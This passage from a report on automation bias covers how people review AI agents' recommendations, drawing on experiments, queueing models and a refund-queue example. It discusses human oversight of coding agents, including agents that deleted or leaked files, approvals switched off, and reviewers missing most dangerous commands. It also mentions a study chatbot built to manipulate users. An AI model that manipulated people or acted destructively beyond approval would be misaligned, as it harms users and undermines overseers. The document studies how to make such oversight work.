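Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite problem in their fact-checking experiment, where people relied too little on the AI's ratings. In the main comparison, which involved 2,000 people, participants who saw GPT-4o's rating for every statement were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% without ratings. They did no better than GPT-4o alone. Whenever the model was fairly confident, with a rating below about 33% or above about 69%, participants would have done better to follow it than to decide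 for themselves.

The cause seems to have been participants' overconfidence in their own knowledge, and there was little sign that they distrusted the model. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues modelled how participants combined the rating with their own impressions, and found that people gave about the right weight to the rating and too much to their impressions.

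The same participants also put in less effort when the model's confidence rating was high, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated at 100% than on one rated at 50%. People can check less and still trust the AI too little, for example by skipping the web search because the AI sounds certain and then overruling it on a hunch. Overconfidence was strongest among people who hadn't used an outside source. For a refund team, a high override rate therefore doesn't prove that anyone opened the payment log.

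This result does not contradict the experiments on physicians and radiologists. Even an ideal reviewer makes more errors with wrong advice than with no advice, because it makes sense to give some weight to a source that is usually right. For example, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time and can't check any further should follow an agent that is right 95% of the time, and will then accept all of its mistakes. The extra errors show how much harm wrong advice does, but whether people trust the AI too much overall depends on how they respond to all of its advice, including advice they should have taken but didn't.

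*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual clinics, found no sign that doctors copied an AI's assessments wholesale. Its chatbot helped to prepare patients' referrals to specialists. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also didn't differ significantly between consultations with and without it. But nobody planted errors, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

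People may also follow advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which counts against a general automation bias. But they were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes.

An average catch rate would hide this pattern. Reviewers could correct most of the agent's errors and still accept its false fraud warnings about customers with foreign names. The shop would find this only by comparing catch rates across groups of customers, which takes a much larger sample than calculating an overall rate.

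### Why the findings differ

Expertise is one candidate. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks from their own work. By contrast, five of the studies that found bias used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts work unlike their own. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. (That makes ten studies, so the count is slightly off somewhere.)

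Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to check properly. This is encouraging for a company whose reviewers know refunds well, but the evidence is only a count of studies that differ in many ways, and it is hard to reconcile with the results for radiologists, who were experts reading mammograms. However, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment, with no patient waiting for the result, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work. It seems safest to expect experienced staff to do better than crowd workers, but not to assume they are immune to the bias.

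Small payments don't seem to substitute for a real stake in the outcome. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. The fact-checkers earned 35 cents for every right answer, plus a chance at $20, and still misjudged how much weight to give their own impressions. Paying people can't make them notice an error they don't know how to recognise, so a refund team that rarely catches misread policies probably needs training in the policy more than a bonus scheme.

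*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can confirm a double charge in seconds, but may need to read three policy documents to decide whether a damaged sofa counts as faulty. Time pressure presumably increases deference more in cases that are slow to check.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the workers who had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Similarly, the effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among Greek teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so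 the evidence is weak, but it suggests that enthusiasts for a new system may not be the best people to review its work.

Staffing the queue with sceptics because of these results would be a mistake, though, since which attitude looks better in an experiment depends largely on how much of the advice is wrong.

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers in Greece | 100% | The same wrong mark from a colleague |
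| Workers checking emissions figures | 57% of the figures that counted | None without AI |
| Physicians in Pakistan | 50% in the group with flawed advice | Right advice |
| Radiologists | 30% after the first ten | Right advice |
| Fact-checkers | About 27% | No advice |

A habit of rejecting the figures helps when 57% of them are wrong, but it would mostly spoil good decisions in a queue where the agent is right 95% of the time. The experiment in which people trusted the AI too little is also the one in which its advice was most often right, which is probably not a coincidence.

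Reviewing is also harder when errors are rare. The workers who checked emissions figures saw an error on more than half of the screens that counted, which must have kept them alert. It made no difference whether their first three figures had been right or wrong. A refund reviewer might see forty sound recommendations before a bad one. Complacency is more likely in such a queue, so even more experienced reviewers could well catch a smaller share of errors than people did in the experiments.

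## How much time reviewers need, and how many cases they can take

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than twelve minutes for each case. A refund reviewer may have four minutes, or two on the Monday after a sale. Reviewers who catch most errors when the queue is short may therefore catch far fewer when it is long.

### What people do when they are short of time

Time pressure seems to make people rely slightly more on a machine's advice, though the direct evidence is thin. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this once without AI and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown.

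The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA testing, but the expert moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it, so time pressure didn't make it more frequent. Time pressure did seem to make the errors in those cases larger, with experts' estimates missing the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

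The result for all the assessments is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the experts' reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. The AI reduced their average error in both conditions, so relying on it helped overall. But a hurried reviewer who follows a good agent may do well on most cases and badly on the few where the agent is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a real clinic comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown may not imitate well.

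Patent examiners provide evidence from real work, on a much larger scale and without AI. The US Patent Office allots examiners hours for each application, and each promotion cuts that time by 10–15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 but 23.4 at GS-14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed individual examiners through their promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. As the allotted time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to argue.

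An examiner who doesn't give a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it, so granting is the default, much like clicking "approve" in a refund queue. Examiners granted more applications when they had less time. In a queue where refusing is quicker, rushed reviewers would presumably refuse more cases wrongly.

Besides cutting the hours, the last two promotions let examiners sign off some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's review. Earlier promotions cut the hours without changing this supervision, which helps to separate the two effects. The office also assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group, so senior examiners don't simply receive better inventions. It is harder to tell whether the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. In support of this, they found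 that patents granted by examiners after promotion to a grade with fewer hours were generally renewed less often and cited less by later patents.

A review can also take almost no time. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test or procedure didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

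At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took Cigna's doctors a combined 100 hours over two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending even one minute on each claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in that period. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. If the former employees are right, the company had designed a process that needed a doctor's signature but not a doctor's judgement. A course on automation bias would have made no difference to it. (Whether such a signature satisfies the law is a matter for the later section on legal requirements.)

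### Approval fatigue

Programmers who supervise coding agents may face hundreds of approval prompts in a session, and some respond by switching the prompts off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents that deleted, damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that would let them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

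These reports can't show how common automatic approval is, or how often it is harmless, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they show that asking for more approvals can leave a company with less review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users of the coding agent avoid approval prompts. They can confine the agent to a restricted environment, which takes work to set up, or skip all permissions, which is unsafe in most situations. Refund reviewers seldom have a setting that skips every approval, but a "select all" box above the approve button would have much the same effect.

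Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. The website Hyrax reports on a more informative test, in which Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways. Anthropic was also making the case for its classifier.

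The 17% is as worrying as the decline, because people missed five out of six dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired. Rest breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. Prompts that show a command but not its effect may cause more of it.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual prompts. This suggests that people read a plan before deciding, but the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because a user may reject a sound plan just because they want something else. A refund team would probably do better to ask reviewers for one decision on the whole case than for separate clicks on the identity check, the amount, the payment method and the message to the customer.

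### A company that doubled its output

One large study appears to show that reviewers can take on far more work without harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

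The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
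| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The stable share of reversals doesn't show that people can review twice as much just as well, because automated review took over part of their work and some changes no longer had a human reviewer. The new arrangement may still have been a good one.

A count of reversals also includes only the errors that somebody notices and undoes. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals would be an even weaker signal for a refund team, because a customer who receives £640 by mistake is unlikely to report it. If the furniture shop doubled each reviewer's load and heard of no errors, it would have learned little about wrongful refunds.

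Reviews have also become thinner in another large set of code changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from their early 2024 level. They fell even on changes with no detectable use of AI, although some of these may have involved AI that left no trace. A shortage of reviewer time would produce this pattern, whatever reviewers thought of AI-written code.

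### Fitting the cases into the day

The number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes this the basic condition for meaningful review. When a team takes on more cases than this allows, some go unreviewed or every case gets less attention.

Suppose the furniture shop has eight reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviews, or 2,880 minutes in total. The shop schedules 2,400 of those minutes and keeps the rest for corrections and surprises, so its planned utilisation is 83%. With 600 cases a day, reviewers can spend 4 minutes on each. If the number of cases rises to 900 a day and the team stays the same size, they can spend 2 minutes 40 seconds on each.

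To estimate how many more errors would escape, the shop needs to know how the chance of missing an error depends on review time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, use the formula

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × e^(−*κr*)

Here *p*(*r*) is the chance that a case still contains an error after *r* minutes of review. Without review, the chance is *p*₀. The chance never falls below *p*∞, however long the review lasts, because some errors can't be found in the material the reviewer has. The reviewer's skill at checking is *κ* (kappa). The higher it is, the larger the share of findable errors removed each minute. Each minute removes fewer errors than the one before.

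Suppose 10% of the agent's recommendations are wrong, 1% would stay wrong after any amount of review, and *κ* is 0.5 per minute. After 4 minutes, the chance of a remaining error is 0.01 + 0.09 × e^(−2), or about 2.2%. After 2 minutes 40 seconds, it is about 3.4%. The team's 2,400 minutes then give these results:

| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Escaped | Catch rate |
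|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4 | 60 | 47 | 13 | 78% |
| 900 | 2.67 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 66% |
| 1,200 | 2 | 120 | 68 | 52 | 57% |
| 2,400 | 1 | 240 | 85 | 155 | 35% |

When the number of cases rises by half, reviewers miss more than twice as many errors. If the shop had hired enough people to keep spending 4 minutes on each of the 900 cases, they would have missed about 20. So about 7 of the 17 additional missed errors come from the larger number of cases, and 10 from spending less time on each case. The manager might not notice the increase, because the reviewers also catch more errors, 60 a day instead of 47.

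Bartolucci and Vivo assumed this formula rather than fitting it to data. It probably overrates very short reviews, because it treats the opening seconds as the most productive, while a reviewer needs about a minute just to read a record like the one for the £640 refund. It also leaves out the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. A company would have to estimate its own *κ*, for instance by giving reviewers different amounts of time for closed cases with known answers.

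### When errors come back as work

Some escaped errors return to the team as complaints, appeals and corrections. If each of the shop's errors takes 20 minutes to put right, the 13 errors on a 600-case day add about 270 minutes, bringing the total to 2,670, or 93% of the 2,880 minutes available. On a 900-case day, the 30 errors add about 610 minutes, bringing the total to 3,010. The team then builds up a backlog, even though it has enough time for the reviews alone.

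Bartolucci and Vivo use the same reasoning to decide when AI relieves an overloaded team. Review time plus expected correction time must be less than the time a person would need to do the case from scratch, however quickly the agent writes its recommendation. On a 600-case day, the shop needs 4 minutes of review per case plus 2.2% of 20 minutes for corrections, or about 4.4 minutes. If a refund takes 6 minutes without the agent, 600 of them take 3,600 minutes, which is too much for the team. The agent can bring the load below 2,880 minutes only if it prepares at least 77% of the cases.

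A review usually has to be justified by the money it saves and the harm it prevents, including harm to customers who never complain. A manager who counted only staff time might decide not to review refunds at all. Without review, 10% of cases would need a 20-minute correction, an average of 2 minutes per case, which is less than half of the 4.4 minutes with review. A former Cigna executive described similar economics to ProPublica, saying it made sense, from a cost perspective, to deny every claim and see which ones came back on appeal. An internal document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks artificially cheap when its errors become work for customers or other teams.

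### Why a nearly full team is slow

The shop's planned utilisation of 83% may look wasteful, since 480 minutes a day have no scheduled work. But cases arrive irregularly and take different amounts of time, so a team with no slack can't recover from a busy hour. For cases that arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average handling time

where *ρ* (rho) is utilisation and *c* measures how much handling times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). Suppose one member of the account security team does all the identity checks that need a person. A check takes 4 minutes on average, and *c* is 1.

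| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |

Going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the wait. At 100%, the average wait keeps growing. The waits would be half as long if every check took exactly 4 minutes, and two and a half times as long if *c* were 2. They are also longer when cases arrive in bunches, as they do after a sale.

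AI can make waits longer even when it saves work, because many cases become quick approvals and a few become long corrections. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, each task takes half an hour to review, but 15% come back for correction, which brings the average to 51 minutes. On their figures, if working by hand would keep the team busy half the time, using AI raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. If working by hand would keep the team busy 90% of the time, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three, because the time saved then matters more than the added variation. A support manager who tracks only the average handling time would expect shorter waits in both situations.

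### Skipping checks without any bias

When a queue is long, each minute on one case delays all the cases behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a sensible reviewer should then check fewer cases, not just check each one faster. The reviewer takes a quick look, judges how likely the recommendation is to be wrong, and reviews it properly only if that chance is above

*θ* / (*κ* × *K*)

where *K* is the loss from an escaped error and *θ* (theta) is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other cases. This is the earlier cost rule for escalation, applied to the minutes of a review.

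Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop £100 and *κ* is again 0.5. In a quiet hour, when a minute costs £1, the reviewer should check anything with more than a 2% chance of error. In a busy hour, a minute might cost £5 because customers are waiting, and the threshold rises to 10%. A refund with a 4% chance of error would get about 1.4 minutes of review in the quiet hour and none in the busy one. For a refund with a 20% chance of error, the right review time would fall from 4.6 minutes to 1.4.

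The threshold can rise just when more cases need careful review. In another example, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky cases more common while keeping the total number of cases the same. Careful reviews take longer, so the queue grows and each minute spent on one case delays more of the others. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now approves recommendations that have almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong. In customer support, busy periods often bring both more cases and harder ones, and each of these changes would raise the threshold.

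This reviewer is weighing the trade-offs correctly and may trust the agent no more than it deserves, even though accepting wrong recommendations without opening the payment log looks like automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it that, since they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. To test whether workload is the problem, a company can give the same reviewers similar cases with plenty of time. If they then catch more of the wrong recommendations, they need fewer cases. If they still miss most of them, they may need a different screen or better training in the policy.

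The reviewer's choice is good for the company only if the reviewer weighs time against possible losses as the company would. A reviewer whose manager ranks them by speed has a personal reason to save time. If nobody traces errors back to the person who approved them, the reviewer also has little reason to worry about the loss. That reviewer could rationally approve nearly everything, even when few cases are waiting.

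### Whether more escalation can make things worse

Some companies respond to an unreliable agent by sending every decision to a person. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens if the reviewer gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. A language model or a set of rules scored the risk of each action, and actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judged perfectly up to a certain number of cases, after which their reliability fell by two percentage points with each additional case until it reached 20%.

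| Cases before fatigue began | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every version, escalating about two thirds of the actions was safer than escalating all of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The percentages also depend on the set of actions, two thirds of which were dangerous. A refund queue in which 4% of recommendations are wrong would have a very different best escalation rate.

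Anthropic's test somewhat supports the general idea, since the testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But they caught only 17% at the start, far below the perfect reviewer in the simulation, so Turan's curve doesn't describe them well.

The result doesn't depend on fatigue, but it does require very short reviews to be nearly useless. On the 2,400-case day in the earlier table, 155 errors get through if reviewers spend a minute on every case, and 193 get through if they spend 4 minutes on each of 600 cases and approve the other 1,800 unseen. So when all cases are equally risky, the formula predicts that a brief look at everything will catch more errors. But if the first minute is spent reading the record and catches nothing, reviewing all 2,400 cases for a minute each would catch no errors, while reviewing 600 for 4 minutes each would catch about 42. Before a company escalates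 everything, it should find out what its reviewers catch in the time they would have for each case.

### What a company can change

Sending reviewers fewer cases gives them more time for each, but this helps only if the company knows which cases it can leave out. If the shop has 900 equally risky cases and approves 300 without review, reviewers get 4 minutes for each of the other 600, but 43 errors escape, compared with 30 when all 900 are reviewed. If instead half the cases have an 18% chance of error and the other half 2%, leaving out the safer half gives reviewers 5 minutes 20 seconds per case, and only 22 errors escape. The shop has to be willing to accept that nine of those errors are in cases nobody reviewed.

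Hiring more staff avoids that choice. To spend 4 minutes on each of the 900 cases and keep the same slack, the shop needs twelve reviewers instead of eight. If a 4-minute review costs £3.50, the extra reviewing costs about £1,050 a day and prevents about ten errors, at roughly £100 each. That would be worth paying for £640 refunds but not for £50 refunds. Frakes and Wasserman later recommended giving patent examiners more time, particularly at the higher pay grades, where the allotted hours are shortest, according to a summary of their proposal by The Hamilton Project (2023). They would also raise examination fees and limit repeat applications, which would reduce the backlog.

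Naito argues that hiring only delays overload if the work keeps growing at a compound rate. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Limiting intake reduces the growth itself. The argument is theoretical, and Naito developed it for courts, patent offices and academic journals, where anyone can use AI to produce more submissions. A furniture shop's refunds can't grow much faster than its sales for long, so hiring may well be enough. An insurer whose customers use AI to write claims and appeals is closer to the situation Naito describes.

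Another common response is to add an AI reviewer ahead of the human ones. The software company that He and colleagues studied did this, and its merge and reversal rates stayed stable. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of a growing workload. The interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they already have too many changes to check. A company that uses it should at least decide in advance which cases may skip human review, as He and colleagues recommend, so that reviewers don't have to decide under pressure.

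A shop can limit how many cases each reviewer receives in an hour and hold the rest in order of deadline, though urgent cases need a way past the limit. While a case waits, the agent can collect missing documents and give the customer a realistic date for an answer. Customers will notice the delay, and some will be annoyed. But managers can see a backlog and act on it, whereas hurried reviews are hard to spot because every case still closes on time.

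For risky cases, the company can set a minimum review time. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives a rough idea of how the minimum should vary. With the shop's *κ* of 0.5, a case that is twice as likely to be wrong, or would cost twice as much if it were, should get about 1.4 more minutes. This leaves less time for other cases. If the shop reserves 8 minutes for each of its 100 riskiest refunds on a 900-case day, the other 800 get 2 minutes each.

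A minimum review time works better as a scheduling rule than as a lock on the approve button. If the button stays locked for 8 minutes, reviewers will probably open the case in one window and work in another until it unlocks. The shop can instead count each risky refund as 8 minutes when it sets each reviewer's daily caseload, and leave those refunds out of any comparison of reviewers' speed.

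## Presenting a case so that the reviewer judges it independently

Even with eight minutes to review a risky refund, a reviewer can spend them looking for reasons to agree. If the screen opens with "Recommended: refund £640", the reviewer reads the payment log with that answer in mind. Designers can change when the recommendation appears, what accompanies it, and how much work it takes to disagree. Researchers have tested most of these changes, usually on members of the public doing short tasks, and few improve decisions without a drawback.

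### Advice at once, on request, or after a first decision

Review screens usually show the recommendation immediately, but a company can hide it behind a button or withhold it until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Both are forms of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before acting on their first impulse. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists early examples, including checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Results in medicine were mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist helped medical students with practice cases, but in another study, training in forcing strategies didn't reduce students' errors.

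*Thinking Twice* (2026) traces the idea of judging first in decisions made with AI to Green and Chen (2019). In the best-known test of forcing, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then revise it.

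| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers. It still undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice, since people without AI got 49% right. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly. A simple "show recommendation" button may work about as well as a compulsory first decision, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

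Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have made participants less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they found the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions when they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out that forcing made people rely less on correct advice. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. With a refund agent that is right 95% of the time, the same effects would lead reviewers to correct about 10 more of the 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and wrongly overturn about 48 more of the 950 right ones. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, but even a one-point loss would cancel the gain.

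Participants also found the forcing screens more complex, and the people who most liked a system tended to do worse when it was wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an expert who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such friction better than people making routine decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that people who already enjoy effortful thinking gain the most. A refund queue is routine work for a mixed group of staff, so a compulsory first decision could easily become a habit of clicking "refund" to get to the next screen.

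### Evidence without a recommendation

Forcing delays the recommendation, but the reviewer still gets help with only one option. Tim Miller raises this objection in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and wants systems to help people weigh several possible answers against the evidence. For a refund request, the reviewer would see the evidence for and against a refund, without a recommendation.

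Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this on 290 people, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Most had help from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. People took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with evidence but no recommendation. They were not significantly more accurate with the evidence.

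The groups differed in the kind of mistake they made. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present, while those who saw only evidence were about as strict as people without AI. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendation moved people closer to neutral, though Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. Whether it is harmful depends on which error is worse. In a refund queue, a lower threshold for approval would mean more refunds that the shop doesn't owe and fewer wrongful refusals.

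Contrary evidence may do more good if it appears before the recommendation rather than next to it. In a similar arrangement to the latter, one of Benk and Miller's groups had a recommendation plus a tool for exploring other interpretations, and their threshold fell about as much as it did with the recommendation alone. For the furniture order, software could fetch the two relevant facts, that the log lists two payments of £640 and that one is still pending.

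### The work of agreeing and disagreeing

Some companies make reviewers write a reason before they can approve, but the evidence for this is discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance into paying more for a lower-rated hotel. Without protection, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the study detected no benefit over having no protection. The researchers suspect that writing used up attention people needed for the message itself, but they didn't test this. With only 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

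In a refund queue, a factual question such as "Is the second payment complete, pending or missing?" might work better than a text box. The reviewer can answer with one click, but only after looking at the log. If the answer rules out the recommendation, the software can flag the conflict. Nobody seems to have tested this on refunds.

Correcting a recommendation should take no more work than accepting it. When workers checking emissions figures had to do extra typing to correct them, they missed more errors, although they also changed fewer correct figures to wrong ones. The shop can offer likely corrections as buttons of equal size, such as "wait for the provider", "change the amount" and "send to account security". If managers want written reasons, they can ask for them on a random tenth of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the recommendation.

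### Explanations and confidence

An explanation can help a reviewer check the advice, or it can just make it more persuasive. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which explanations helped. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted wrong suggestions least often with full explanations, more often with partial ones, and most often with none. In both tasks, people can usually confirm an answer once they know where to look.

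The meal experiment included questions where the explanation didn't expose the simulated AI's error. The AI had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave sensible figures for the replacements, so participants had to notice that something was missing from the list. They answered only 8% of these questions correctly. *Who Does What?* also cites a finding that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the group with explanations lowered its threshold the most.

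One way to test an explanation is to ask whether it would look different if the recommendation were wrong. For the £640 refund, "customers charged twice are entitled to a refund" is true and persuasive, but it doesn't help the reviewer if the second payment never completes. "Payment log, 10:41: second payment pending" is shorter and gives the reviewer something to check.

Confidence figures have a similar weakness. In one version of the meal experiment, participants also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Such displays can help, since physicians in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 did better when the screen rated the reliability of the advice. But language models' own figures are often poorly calibrated, and a high figure made the fact-checkers check less. The shop could instead show how often the agent was wrong in similar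 cases, for example "the agent was wrong in 1 of 6 cases with a pending payment". It would need enough closed cases of each kind to calculate this.

### Warnings about error

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, since it takes a few seconds to read and requires no redesign. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played the part of doctors and sorted images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI labelled the first 60 images and got ten wrong, all of one type in which dark and light cells were closely balanced. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI. The table gives their error rates on the type of image the AI got wrong.

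| Experiment | Warning | With the AI: warned / not warned | After the AI: warned / not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 13% / 29% | 7% / 19% |
| 198 online participants | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% / about 30% | about 14% / about 28% |
| 243 online participants | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% / 35% | 15% / 24% |

Another group of students read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information in a more flattering form. These students' own error rate when using the AI was 20%, which fell between the other two groups' rates and was not clearly different from either. Stating the error rate instead of the accuracy takes no extra effort, so it is worth doing even though the evidence for it is weak.

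The third experiment is the most informative because it included a group that never had the AI. That group got 4% of the same images wrong in the first phase, so wrong advice raised the error rate roughly eightfold. The warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, which weakens that conclusion. The same warning had worked in the second experiment, which suggests that its effect is small or depends on conditions nobody has identified.

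The students who received no information followed much of the AI's bad advice even though they guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, slightly more than the true 17%. They needed to know which recommendations were wrong. That may be why the warnings about particular messages in *AI Watchdog* worked better, although the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

A line saying "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of every refund screen is therefore unlikely to achieve much. A better warning, such as "The second payment is still pending," would appear only when a record contradicts the recommendation. Such warnings need testing too, because reviewers who see many false alarms will start to ignore the real ones. The program that triggered the warnings in *AI Watchdog* matched the researchers' script 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment.

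The errors people made after the AI was turned off also matter for training. A new employee who learns the refund policy by approving an agent's recommendations may learn the agent's mistakes as well.

### Prompts that state consequences

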